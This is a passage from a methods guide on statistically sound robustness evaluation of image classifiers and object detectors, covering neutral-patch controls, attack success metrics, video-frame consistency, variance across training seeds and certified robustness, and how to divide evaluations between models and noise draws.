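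Testing a neutral patch can change how a result is interpreted. Wu and colleagues report that a patch trained to hide people also suppresses most other classes of object. On aeroplanes, the trained patch cut AP from 77.5 to 2.0, but a grey patch cut it to 3.0. Nearly all of the loss would therefore have occurred without the trained pattern, which makes it weak evidence of transfer. On television sets, AP fell from 75.4 to 12.4 with the trained patch and only to 61.8 with the grey one, so the pattern clearly matters for that class.

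For printed posters, the team photographed people holding no poster, a white poster, and the best patch upside down. The upside-down poster worked poorly as an attack even though it has the same colours and textures as the upright one, which suggests that detectors respond to the particular pattern and not to any busy surface.

### Deciding when a patch has hidden something

A detector can have a low AP and still detect the person. Cao and colleagues show examples where a patch breaks one box into several smaller ones, or leaves a single box around the upper body. None of these boxes reaches an IoU of 0.5 with the whole person, so AP falls almost to zero, although a self-driving car would still have a reason to brake. Wu and colleagues saw the same fragmentation with printed clothing, which lowered AP more than it raised the share of people who went undetected.

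Cao and colleagues propose a stricter measure, which counts a person as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps them. The attack counts as successful on an image if at least one person in it is hidden. This measure avoids the exaggeration but can undercount hidden people, because in a crowd the box around a neighbour may overlap a person the detector no longer finds.

They first remove all images in which the detector finds no person before the patch is added, since an attack can't hide someone the detector never found. Because this filter works on whole images, an image with two people stays in the test even if the detector finds only one of them in the clean run. If the results were measured against human annotations, the other person would then count as hidden by the patch. Using the clean detections as the reference, as Cao and colleagues do in their definition of an attack, prevents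 this. As with classifiers, the selected images also need a second clean run.

#### APRICOT's exclusion rules

Some patches make detectors find objects that aren't there. Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019), in *APRICOT*, collected 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches of this kind, taken by 20 volunteers in public places. Every photograph contains a patch, so there is no matching photograph of the scene without one. To exclude detections that the patch did not cause, the team counted a detection only if it met three conditions:

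- Its IoU with the patch is at least 0.10. A box inside the patch can therefore be as small as a tenth of the patch's area, which matters because patches often trigger many small detections.
- Its box is no more than twice the size of the patch. This excludes, for example, a bench on which someone has placed the patch.
- Its confidence is above 0.30, the standard threshold for the detectors they used.

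With these rules, patches made for Faster R-CNN and tested on it caused at least one false detection in 43% of photographs and a detection of the intended class in 17%. When the patches were pasted into images digitally, the rates were 89% and 50%.

The rules are a reasonable substitute for clean photographs, but they can't replace a neutral patch. In the digital tests, square patches often produced detections of kites and round ones detections of doughnuts. A plain square of card might therefore cause some of the same false detections. The detection rate for the intended class is better evidence that the printed pattern works, since there is no obvious reason for a detector to mistake a square card for a suitcase or a cat.

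#### Failures on benign views

A detector may miss a traffic sign from a distance or from the side even when nobody has tampered with it. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, account for this by building three-dimensional reconstructions of real scenes and rendering them with and without a patch from the same viewpoints. They use 59 scenes centred on an object and 28 driving scenes, with 2,457 views of each. For attacks that make an object disappear, they report

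attack gain = share of views missed with the patch − share missed without it.

Invented numbers show what the subtraction does:

| Views | Missed with patch | Missed without patch | Attack gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 60% | 5% | 55 points |
| Distant | 95% | 90% | 5 points |

With the patch, the detector fails most often at a distance, but the patch adds little to the failure rate there. The detector found the sign in only 10% of the distant views without the patch, so the patch could raise the failure rate by at most 10 percentage points. The small increase therefore doesn't prove that the patch is weak at that range.

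The benign views contain no patch, so attack gain includes the effect of covering part of the object, by default 20% of it. Rendering a grey patch into the same scenes would separate this effect from that of the pattern. The renderings also only approximate real photographs. When Yuan and Zhang compared the two, using a classifier instead of a detector, the attack succeeded in 45.3% of the photographs and 46.0% of the renderings overall. But for nearly frontal views from three metres or more, it succeeded in 24.7% of the photographs and 42.2% of the renderings.

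### Adjacent video frames

A detector can make different errors on consecutive video frames, which look like a convenient source of repeat runs, even when its accuracy stays the same. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Tung, Goel and colleagues, 2022) shows two frames taken 0.03 seconds apart, each with the same four people. The detector Mask R-CNN misses a woman in one frame and a man in the other, so it finds three of the four people both times and its accuracy doesn't change.

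To measure this, Tung and colleagues use videos in which annotators have given each person an identity that persists from frame to frame. For two neighbouring frames,

consistency = (shared objects − objects detected in only one frame) / shared objects.

In the example, four people appear in both frames and the detector finds two of them in only one frame, so consistency is (4 − 2)/4 = 50%. Four standard detectors had average consistency between 83.2% and 97.1% over whole videos. Consistency, like a flip rate, should be reported alongside accuracy.

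Adjacent frames are not repeat runs, because their pixels differ. People move slightly, the sensor adds new noise and the light may change. Tung and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to such natural distortions, and they raised consistency by as much as 5.1% with corrections such as sharpening or lossy compression. Their confidence threshold of 0.7 probably adds to the inconsistency, since a small change in the image can move a score from 0.71 to 0.69.

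An experimenter who used neighbouring frames to estimate the noise floor would therefore set it too high and might dismiss a real effect of the perturbation. The difference between neighbouring frames is still useful for judging the size of an effect. A perturbation that changes fewer detections than change over 0.03 seconds of ordinary video will rarely matter to a system that processes video.

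## Repeating over perturbations, attacks and trained models

To show that a particular model loses accuracy under a type of noise, the experimenter has to repeat the test with new noise samples, because the model's weights are fixed and only the noise is random. A claim that a training method makes models more robust covers every model the method could produce, so the experimenter has to train several.

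| Claim | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| This model loses accuracy under this noise | The noise pattern |
| This model withstands this attack | The attack, from other random starting points |
| This training method makes models more robust | The training, with other seeds |

More test images can't replace repeated training. Suppose a method produces models whose accuracy under blur ranges from 38% to 42%, depending on the seed. Testing one of them on a million blurred photographs might show that its accuracy is very close to 41.3%, but the next model from the same method could still score 38.5%.

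### Repeating the noise

If every image gets its own random pattern, lucky and unlucky patterns largely cancel out over a large test set. If a new set of patterns changes whether 4% of the images are classified correctly, the formula for repeat clean runs gives a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.06 percentage points for 50,000 images and 0.63 points for 500. Repeating the test with new noise therefore matters most for small test sets.

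Repeating over perturbations also matters when all the images share one random element, such as a single noise texture or a single trained patch. An unlucky texture affects every image at once, so adding images doesn't average out its effect. Even an experiment on 50,000 images can't measure how much results vary between patches if it uses only one patch.

Experimenters should generate each perturbed image once, save it in a lossless format and give it to every model. Saving only the seed is riskier, because a later version of the software may produce different random numbers from the same seed. If each model gets fresh noise, part of the difference between two models comes from the noise. For example, if redrawing the noise changes each model's accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the difference between two models has a standard deviation of 0.28 points when their noise is drawn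 separately. Sharing the noise reduces this to 0.13 points if its effects on the two models have a correlation of 0.8.

The same reasoning applies to severities. The experimenter can draw one standard pattern z for an image x and use x + 15z, x + 25z and x + 40z, so that only the strength changes. With a new pattern at each level, an image might get a damaging one at 25 and a harmless one at 40, and accuracy would seem to recover as the noise grew.

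Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) used matched images in *Geometric Parrots*, a benchmark of computer-generated scenes for vision-language models. They rendered a core set of scenes again with Gaussian grain at standard deviations of 15, 25 and 40, and asked ten commercial models the same questions about the same images at each level. Claude Opus 5 lost the most, falling from 62.4% on the clean scenes to 56.2% at the strongest grain. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 64.1% on the clean scenes, 65.5% at the mildest grain and 64.0% at the strongest.

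The clean and noisy scores have to come from the same set of images. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 68.9% in the benchmark's main test, which is higher than its clean score on the images used for the noise test, presumably because the main test included other images. Subtracting its noisy score from 68.9% would give a loss of 4.9 points instead of 0.1.

Jawaid and colleagues warn against treating the small differences in this test as a precise measure of robustness. Six of the ten models lost less than 2.6 points, and commercial models can change their answers between identical calls. A second set of grain patterns and a repeat clean run would help separate the effect of the grain from variation between patterns and between calls.

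### Repeating the attack

An adversarial attack often starts from a random point within its budget and improves the image step by step, so it may succeed on an image with one random seed and fail with another. The RobustBench leaderboard ranks models by accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks that counts a model as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. When the RobustBench team repeated AutoAttack with four random seeds, the models' accuracies varied very little.

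So for ordinary models, one run of AutoAttack is probably representative of other runs, but consistent results don't show that the attack is strong. If a bug prevents an attack from using the model's gradients, it may fail on the same images with every seed, and a model with an accuracy of 80% in all four runs could still be easy to fool. The sanity tests in the checklist by Carlini and colleagues are better at catching such bugs than repeated runs.

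Averaging also suits repeated noise better than repeated attacks. Nobody chooses the noise in a camera sensor, so the average over noise patterns describes what a user can expect. An attacker can try several seeds on each image and keep whichever works, so an image should count as a failure if any seed fools the model. Suppose three seeds fool a model on 450, 452 and 449 of 1,000 images, and 458 images fail under at least one seed. The average accuracy under a single attack is 55.0%, but the accuracy against an attacker who tries all three seeds is 54.2%.

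For a deterministic model, it is fair to count an image as a failure if the attack succeeds under at least one seed, because each successful attack produces an image that anyone can check. The count depends on the number of seeds, so a comparison between two models needs the same number for both. If the model's outputs vary between runs on the same image, the saved attack images also need to be run through the model again.

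#### Randomised defences

Some defences add randomness, for example by resizing the image to a random size before each call to the model. They can look strong without making the model much more robust. The attack uses the model's gradients to estimate which way to change each pixel, and the randomness makes those estimates noisy, which weakens the attack and leaves more answers correct.

An attacker can often get around a randomised defence by averaging gradients over many random draws, or by trying again. If an altered image fools the model on 20% of calls, it has an 89% chance of fooling the model at least once in ten calls. An evaluation that calls the model once per image would count that image as a success for the defence four times out of five.

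Fixing the defence's seed makes the evaluation repeatable but changes what it measures, since the model is now deterministic and an attacker who knows the seed can attack it directly. Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing the randomness as a check on the attack, which should then succeed. If it doesn't, the attack itself may be faulty. They also recommend averaging over the randomness when attacking the defence as deployed.

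RobustBench avoids the problem by accepting only models with a deterministic forward pass. That is a sensible rule for a leaderboard, because a random model can classify the same image correctly on one call and wrongly on the next, and "accuracy under attack" then needs a new definition. Randomness can still be useful in a defence. Randomised smoothing, for example, takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image and derives a statistical guarantee from the result. But a higher score under a standard attack isn't enough to show that a random defence works.

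### How much of the spread between seeds is real

A training seed determines the initial weights, the order of the images and the random changes made to them during training. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small classifier with 10,000 different seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. On ImageNet, he fine-tuned three pretrained models 50 times each. Each model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, with a gap of just under half a point between its best and worst runs.

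Picard argues that researchers would consider gaps of this size significant, and that they may unintentionally select lucky seeds by adjusting a model until it scores well. He recommends reporting the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum. The minimum and maximum need to be reported with the number of seeds, because the range between them grows as seeds are added. The range was about 8 standard deviations for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 models and about 4 to 5 for each set of 50 models on ImageNet.

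Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, found a similar spread but interpreted it differently. He trained a classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 points. When he split the 10,000 test images in half, the quarter of models that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Their good scores came almost entirely from which images happened to be in the first half.

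He makes this precise with a formula. For a test set of n images, the expected variance of test accuracy between training runs is

(1 − 1/n) × variance between models + (1/n) × average variance per image.

The "variance between models" is how much their accuracies would differ on an unlimited supply of new images from the same source. The second term comes from images that some models get right and others get wrong. If a share p of the models gets an image right, the variance for that image is p(1 − p).

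If errors on different images were independent, the second term alone would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points on CIFAR-10, compared with the observed 0.149. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation between models of √(0.149² − 0.145²) ≈ 0.03 points. For 1,000 ResNet-18 models on ImageNet, Jordan estimates it at 0.034 points. So a model's underlying clean accuracy does vary between seeds, but much less than its test score does.

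Picard's warning still applies despite this argument, because when a paper compares two single runs, a lucky test score can look like a better method. A paired test on the images addresses most of that risk, but it doesn't account for the variance between models. As n grows, the formula's second term shrinks towards zero while the first doesn't change, so thousands of extra images can't replace a second trained model.

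For clean accuracy, the first term is small enough to ignore in most comparisons. Jordan found that this isn't true when the test images differ from the training images. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same classes, the standard deviation between models was 0.257 points, more than seven times the figure for ordinary ImageNet photographs, and he doesn't know why. Corrupted images also differ from the training images, so the first term can't be ignored in robustness experiments.

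### Similar clean scores, different robustness

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 ResNet-50 models that differed only in their seed. They also fine-tuned one large pretrained model, BiT, 30 times, with different seeds and different ways of initializing the new weights. They tested all the models on ImageNet-C at the highest severity and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy, followed in brackets by the standard deviation between models in percentage points.

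| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The pixelation result can't be finite-sample noise. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, the second term in Jordan's formula contributes a standard deviation of at most 0.5/√n, or 0.22 points for 50,000 images. The observed standard deviation for ResNet-50 is more than ten times that. If the accuracies are roughly normally distributed, two ResNet-50 models from the same training code will differ by more than 3.4 points on pixelated images about a third of the time. A researcher who trained one of them with a new method that had no effect could easily report an improvement.

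The spread also differs by corruption and model. The ResNet-50 models differ most under pixelation, while the BiT models differ most under the contrast corruption. A spread measured on one kind of model is therefore only a rough guide to the spread on another.

D'Amour and colleagues found only weak correlations between clean accuracy and accuracy on each ImageNet-C corruption, and all the confidence intervals included zero. Clean accuracy therefore did not predict which models were more robust. This makes sense if the differences in clean accuracy were mostly noise, as Jordan's results suggest.

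Pairs of the ResNet-50 models gave different labels to 16% of the clean images on average, despite their nearly identical accuracies. Each trained model therefore needs its own clean reference run. If someone retrains a model and compares its perturbed outputs with the old model's clean outputs, about one label in six could differ even if the perturbation has no effect.

### Eight seeds of one method

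*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method that keeps the early filters whose outputs change least when the image is corrupted, and replaces the others with shuffled and flipped copies of the ones it keeps. Yang, Shi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with eight seeds and published every result. ImageNetV2-C applies the same 15 types of corruption to ImageNetV2, a separately collected test set. The last row gives standard deviations calculated from the published accuracies.

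| | Clean ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNetV2-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, one model | 69.2% | 32.9% | 24.4% |
| Seed 1 | 68.5% | 34.2% | 25.8% |
| Seed 2 | 68.4% | 35.1% | 26.5% |
| Seed 3 | 68.2% | 34.9% | 26.3% |
| Seed 4 | 68.5% | 35.3% | 26.6% |
| Seed 5 | 68.3% | 35.4% | 26.6% |
| Seed 6 | 68.2% | 35.0% | 26.4% |
| Seed 7 | 68.2% | 35.8% | 27.0% |
| Seed 8 | 68.5% | 37.6% | 28.9% |
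| Standard deviation of the eight | 0.14 points | 1.0 points | 0.9 points |

Accuracy on ImageNet-C varies about seven times as much across the eight seeds as clean accuracy does, so stable clean accuracy is not evidence of stable robustness. Seeds 1 and 8 have the same clean accuracy, but one has the lowest accuracy of the eight on corrupted images and the other has the highest, a difference of 3.4 points.

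Much of the spread comes from seed 8. Without it, the standard deviation on ImageNet-C would be 0.5 points, still several times the clean figure. But there is no good reason to leave it out, because a researcher who trains one model could get a seed like it. The eight models do differ in robustness. Apart from one tie, they rank in the same order on ImageNetV2-C as on ImageNet-C, although the photographs are different, so the spread doesn't look like luck with the test images.

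Yang and colleagues describe the variance as minimal and the gains as stable across seeds. The claim about gains is fair, since all eight models trained with the new method beat the ordinary model on ImageNet-C, the weakest by 1.3 points. But the ordinary model is a single run. If ordinary training also has a standard deviation of 1.0 points, the average gain of 2.5 points is about 2.4 standard errors from zero, which is barely significant with so few models. A few more runs of ordinary training would settle whether the gain is real better than more runs of the new method.

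The paper also compares more than 30 classifiers with and without the method, and the average corruption error was lower with it every time. If only the seeds mattered, each comparison would be about equally likely to go either way, so the consistent result is strong evidence that the method lowers the error. It is weaker evidence of how large the gain is for any one network.

Small differences between versions of the method are much less convincing. Six ways of altering the copied filters scored between 34.9% and 35.6% on ImageNet-C, and the paper adopts the one with the highest score. But apparently the same default version scores from 34.3% to 35.6% across the paper's comparisons, so these figures can't show that it is better than the alternatives.

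#### Detectors

The gains for object detectors are also small. On corrupted COCO images, mAP rose from 17.5 to 18.2 for Faster R-CNN and from 19.9 to 22.1 for YOLOv5s, with one figure for each version. Judging these gains requires knowing how much mAP on the corrupted images varies between seeds. Knowing that clean mAP varies by only a tenth or two would not help much, because the classifiers' clean scores were also steady.

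All seven detectors in the paper improved, but they may not be seven independent tests. Several use a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. If they share one ResNet-50 trained with the method and another trained without it, a lucky seed in that pair would help all of them. Repeating only the detector training would not reveal this.

### Certified robustness

A verifier tries to prove, rather than test with attacks, that no change up to a given size can alter the label a model gives an image. A model's certified robustness is the share of images for which the verifier finds a proof. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST and ten to recognise frost in images of the surface of Mars. They ran the verifier on 100 images per model.

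| | Standard deviation of accuracy | Standard deviation of certified robustness |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.057 points | 20.5 to 28.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.198 points | 4.9 to 11.8 points |

The ranges cover different sizes of allowed change. The highest MNIST figure comes from a size at which the verifier certified 54% of images on average. Many images were therefore close to the limit, so the verifier could certify many more of them for a slightly more robust model.

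The contrast between the columns comes partly from the design. Le and Cao stopped training each network when its test accuracy reached a set threshold (99.4% for MNIST), which forced the accuracies to be similar. The verifier was also limited to five minutes per image, so it may have run out of time on images for which it found no proof.

Even so, the MNIST spread is real. With 100 images, finite-sample noise could produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points if the results for different images were independent. When Le and Cao split the images into halves, the models' scores on the two halves correlated at 0.97 to 0.99. The Mars results are less clear. Most standard deviations are close to 5 points, and the correlations between halves range from 0.31 to 0.83, so finite-sample noise could account for much of the spread at some sizes.

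Le and Cao also collected 11 papers that claim improvements of 2 to 10 points in certified robustness, none with a confidence interval. They conclude that such improvements are unconvincing. Their evidence is a good reason to ask for repeats, but it doesn't show that the improvements are noise. The ten MNIST networks had ordinary training, and networks trained specifically for certification may vary less.

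### Dividing the evaluations between models and draws

Suppose an experimenter can afford ten evaluations under random noise. They could test one model with ten noise draws, or train several models and give each fewer draws. Write the accuracy of model i under draw j as

accuracy = overall mean + effect of model i + effect of draw j on that model.

Averaging over S models, with R independent draws for each, divides the model effects by S and the draw effects by SR. With the test images held fixed, the variance of the mean is

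model variance / S + draw variance / (S × R).

The table uses a standard deviation of 1.0 points between models, as in the ImageNet-C results above, and an assumed 0.2 points between draws.

| Models | Draws per model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | √(1.00/1 + 0.04/10) = 1.00 points |
| 2 | 5 | √(1.00/2 + 0.04/10) = 0.71 points |
| 5 | 2 | √(1.00/5 + 0.04/10) = 0.45 points |
| 10 | 1 | √(1.00/10 + 0.04/10) = 0.32 points |

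All four rows use ten evaluations, so the draws contribute the same small amount of variance in each row, and only the number of models changes the standard error. With five models, raising the draws from two to ten would lower the standard error by less than 0.01 points. Training takes far more compute than testing, so the last row may be impractical, but adding a second model lowers the standard error more than any number of extra draws would.

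The first row would look better in practice than it does here, because an experimenter with one model can't see the variation between models. Ten draws would give accuracies that differ by a few tenths of a point, with a standard error of 0.06. That standard error is correct for the claim about this model but about 16 times too small for the claim about the method.

The formula assumes that each model gets its own draws. If all the models share the same saved patterns, an effect those patterns have on every model stays in the mean no matter how many models there are. Subtracting one method's mean from another's cancels this effect, so shared patterns are still better for comparing methods.

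Sharing training seeds between methods doesn't have the same benefit. Jordan confirms an earlier finding that very small changes at the start of training can produce almost the full variation between runs, though this depends on how long training lasts. Two methods that start from seed 7 soon follow unrelated paths, so the analysis should treat the two groups of models as independent rather than paired.

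With few models, the interval also has to be wider than twice the standard error. With five models per method and the standard errors above, a difference between two methods must be at least about 1.5 points to be significant at the 5% level. The standard deviation is also uncertain. A standard deviation of 1.0 measured on eight models is compatible with a true value from about 0.7 to 2.0, even if the scores follow a normal distribution, and seed 8 suggests that they may not.

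### When retraining is too expensive

Many experimenters can't train a large model twice, and nobody outside the company that owns a commercial model can retrain it. They can still make well-supported claims about the model they have. To support a claim such as "this checkpoint loses 6 points under this noise", they only need to repeat the noise and compute an interval over images. The report should name the checkpoint and state that only one trained model was tested, so that readers don't assume the interval applies to the training method in general.

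If the claim has to be about a method, there are cheaper sources of evidence than full retraining:

- Fine-tuning one pretrained model several times gives a lower estimate of the spread, because all the runs share their starting weights. Picard expects his ImageNet figures to be too low for this reason.
- Retraining a smaller version several times gives a rough idea of the spread, though the ResNet-50 and BiT results show how different two models can be.
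- Testing the method on several architectures, with and without it, shows whether the direction of the effect is consistent.
- Public checkpoints sometimes include several seeds of the same model.

A standard deviation borrowed from similar models can at least show whether a result is worth discussing. If those models' scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 points across seeds, the difference between two single models has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and a difference under about 2.8 points could plausibly be seed variation. An experimenter who finds a gain of 0.7 points should report the two checkpoints' scores without claiming that one method is more robust.

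However many models are trained, the experimenter should fix the seeds before seeing any perturbed results and report every run. Reporting only the best of the eight seeds in the table above would raise the ImageNet-C result from the average of 35.4% to 37.6%. That model may well do better on new corrupted images too, since the differences between these models were real, but anyone who trains a new model with the same method should expect about 35.4%.
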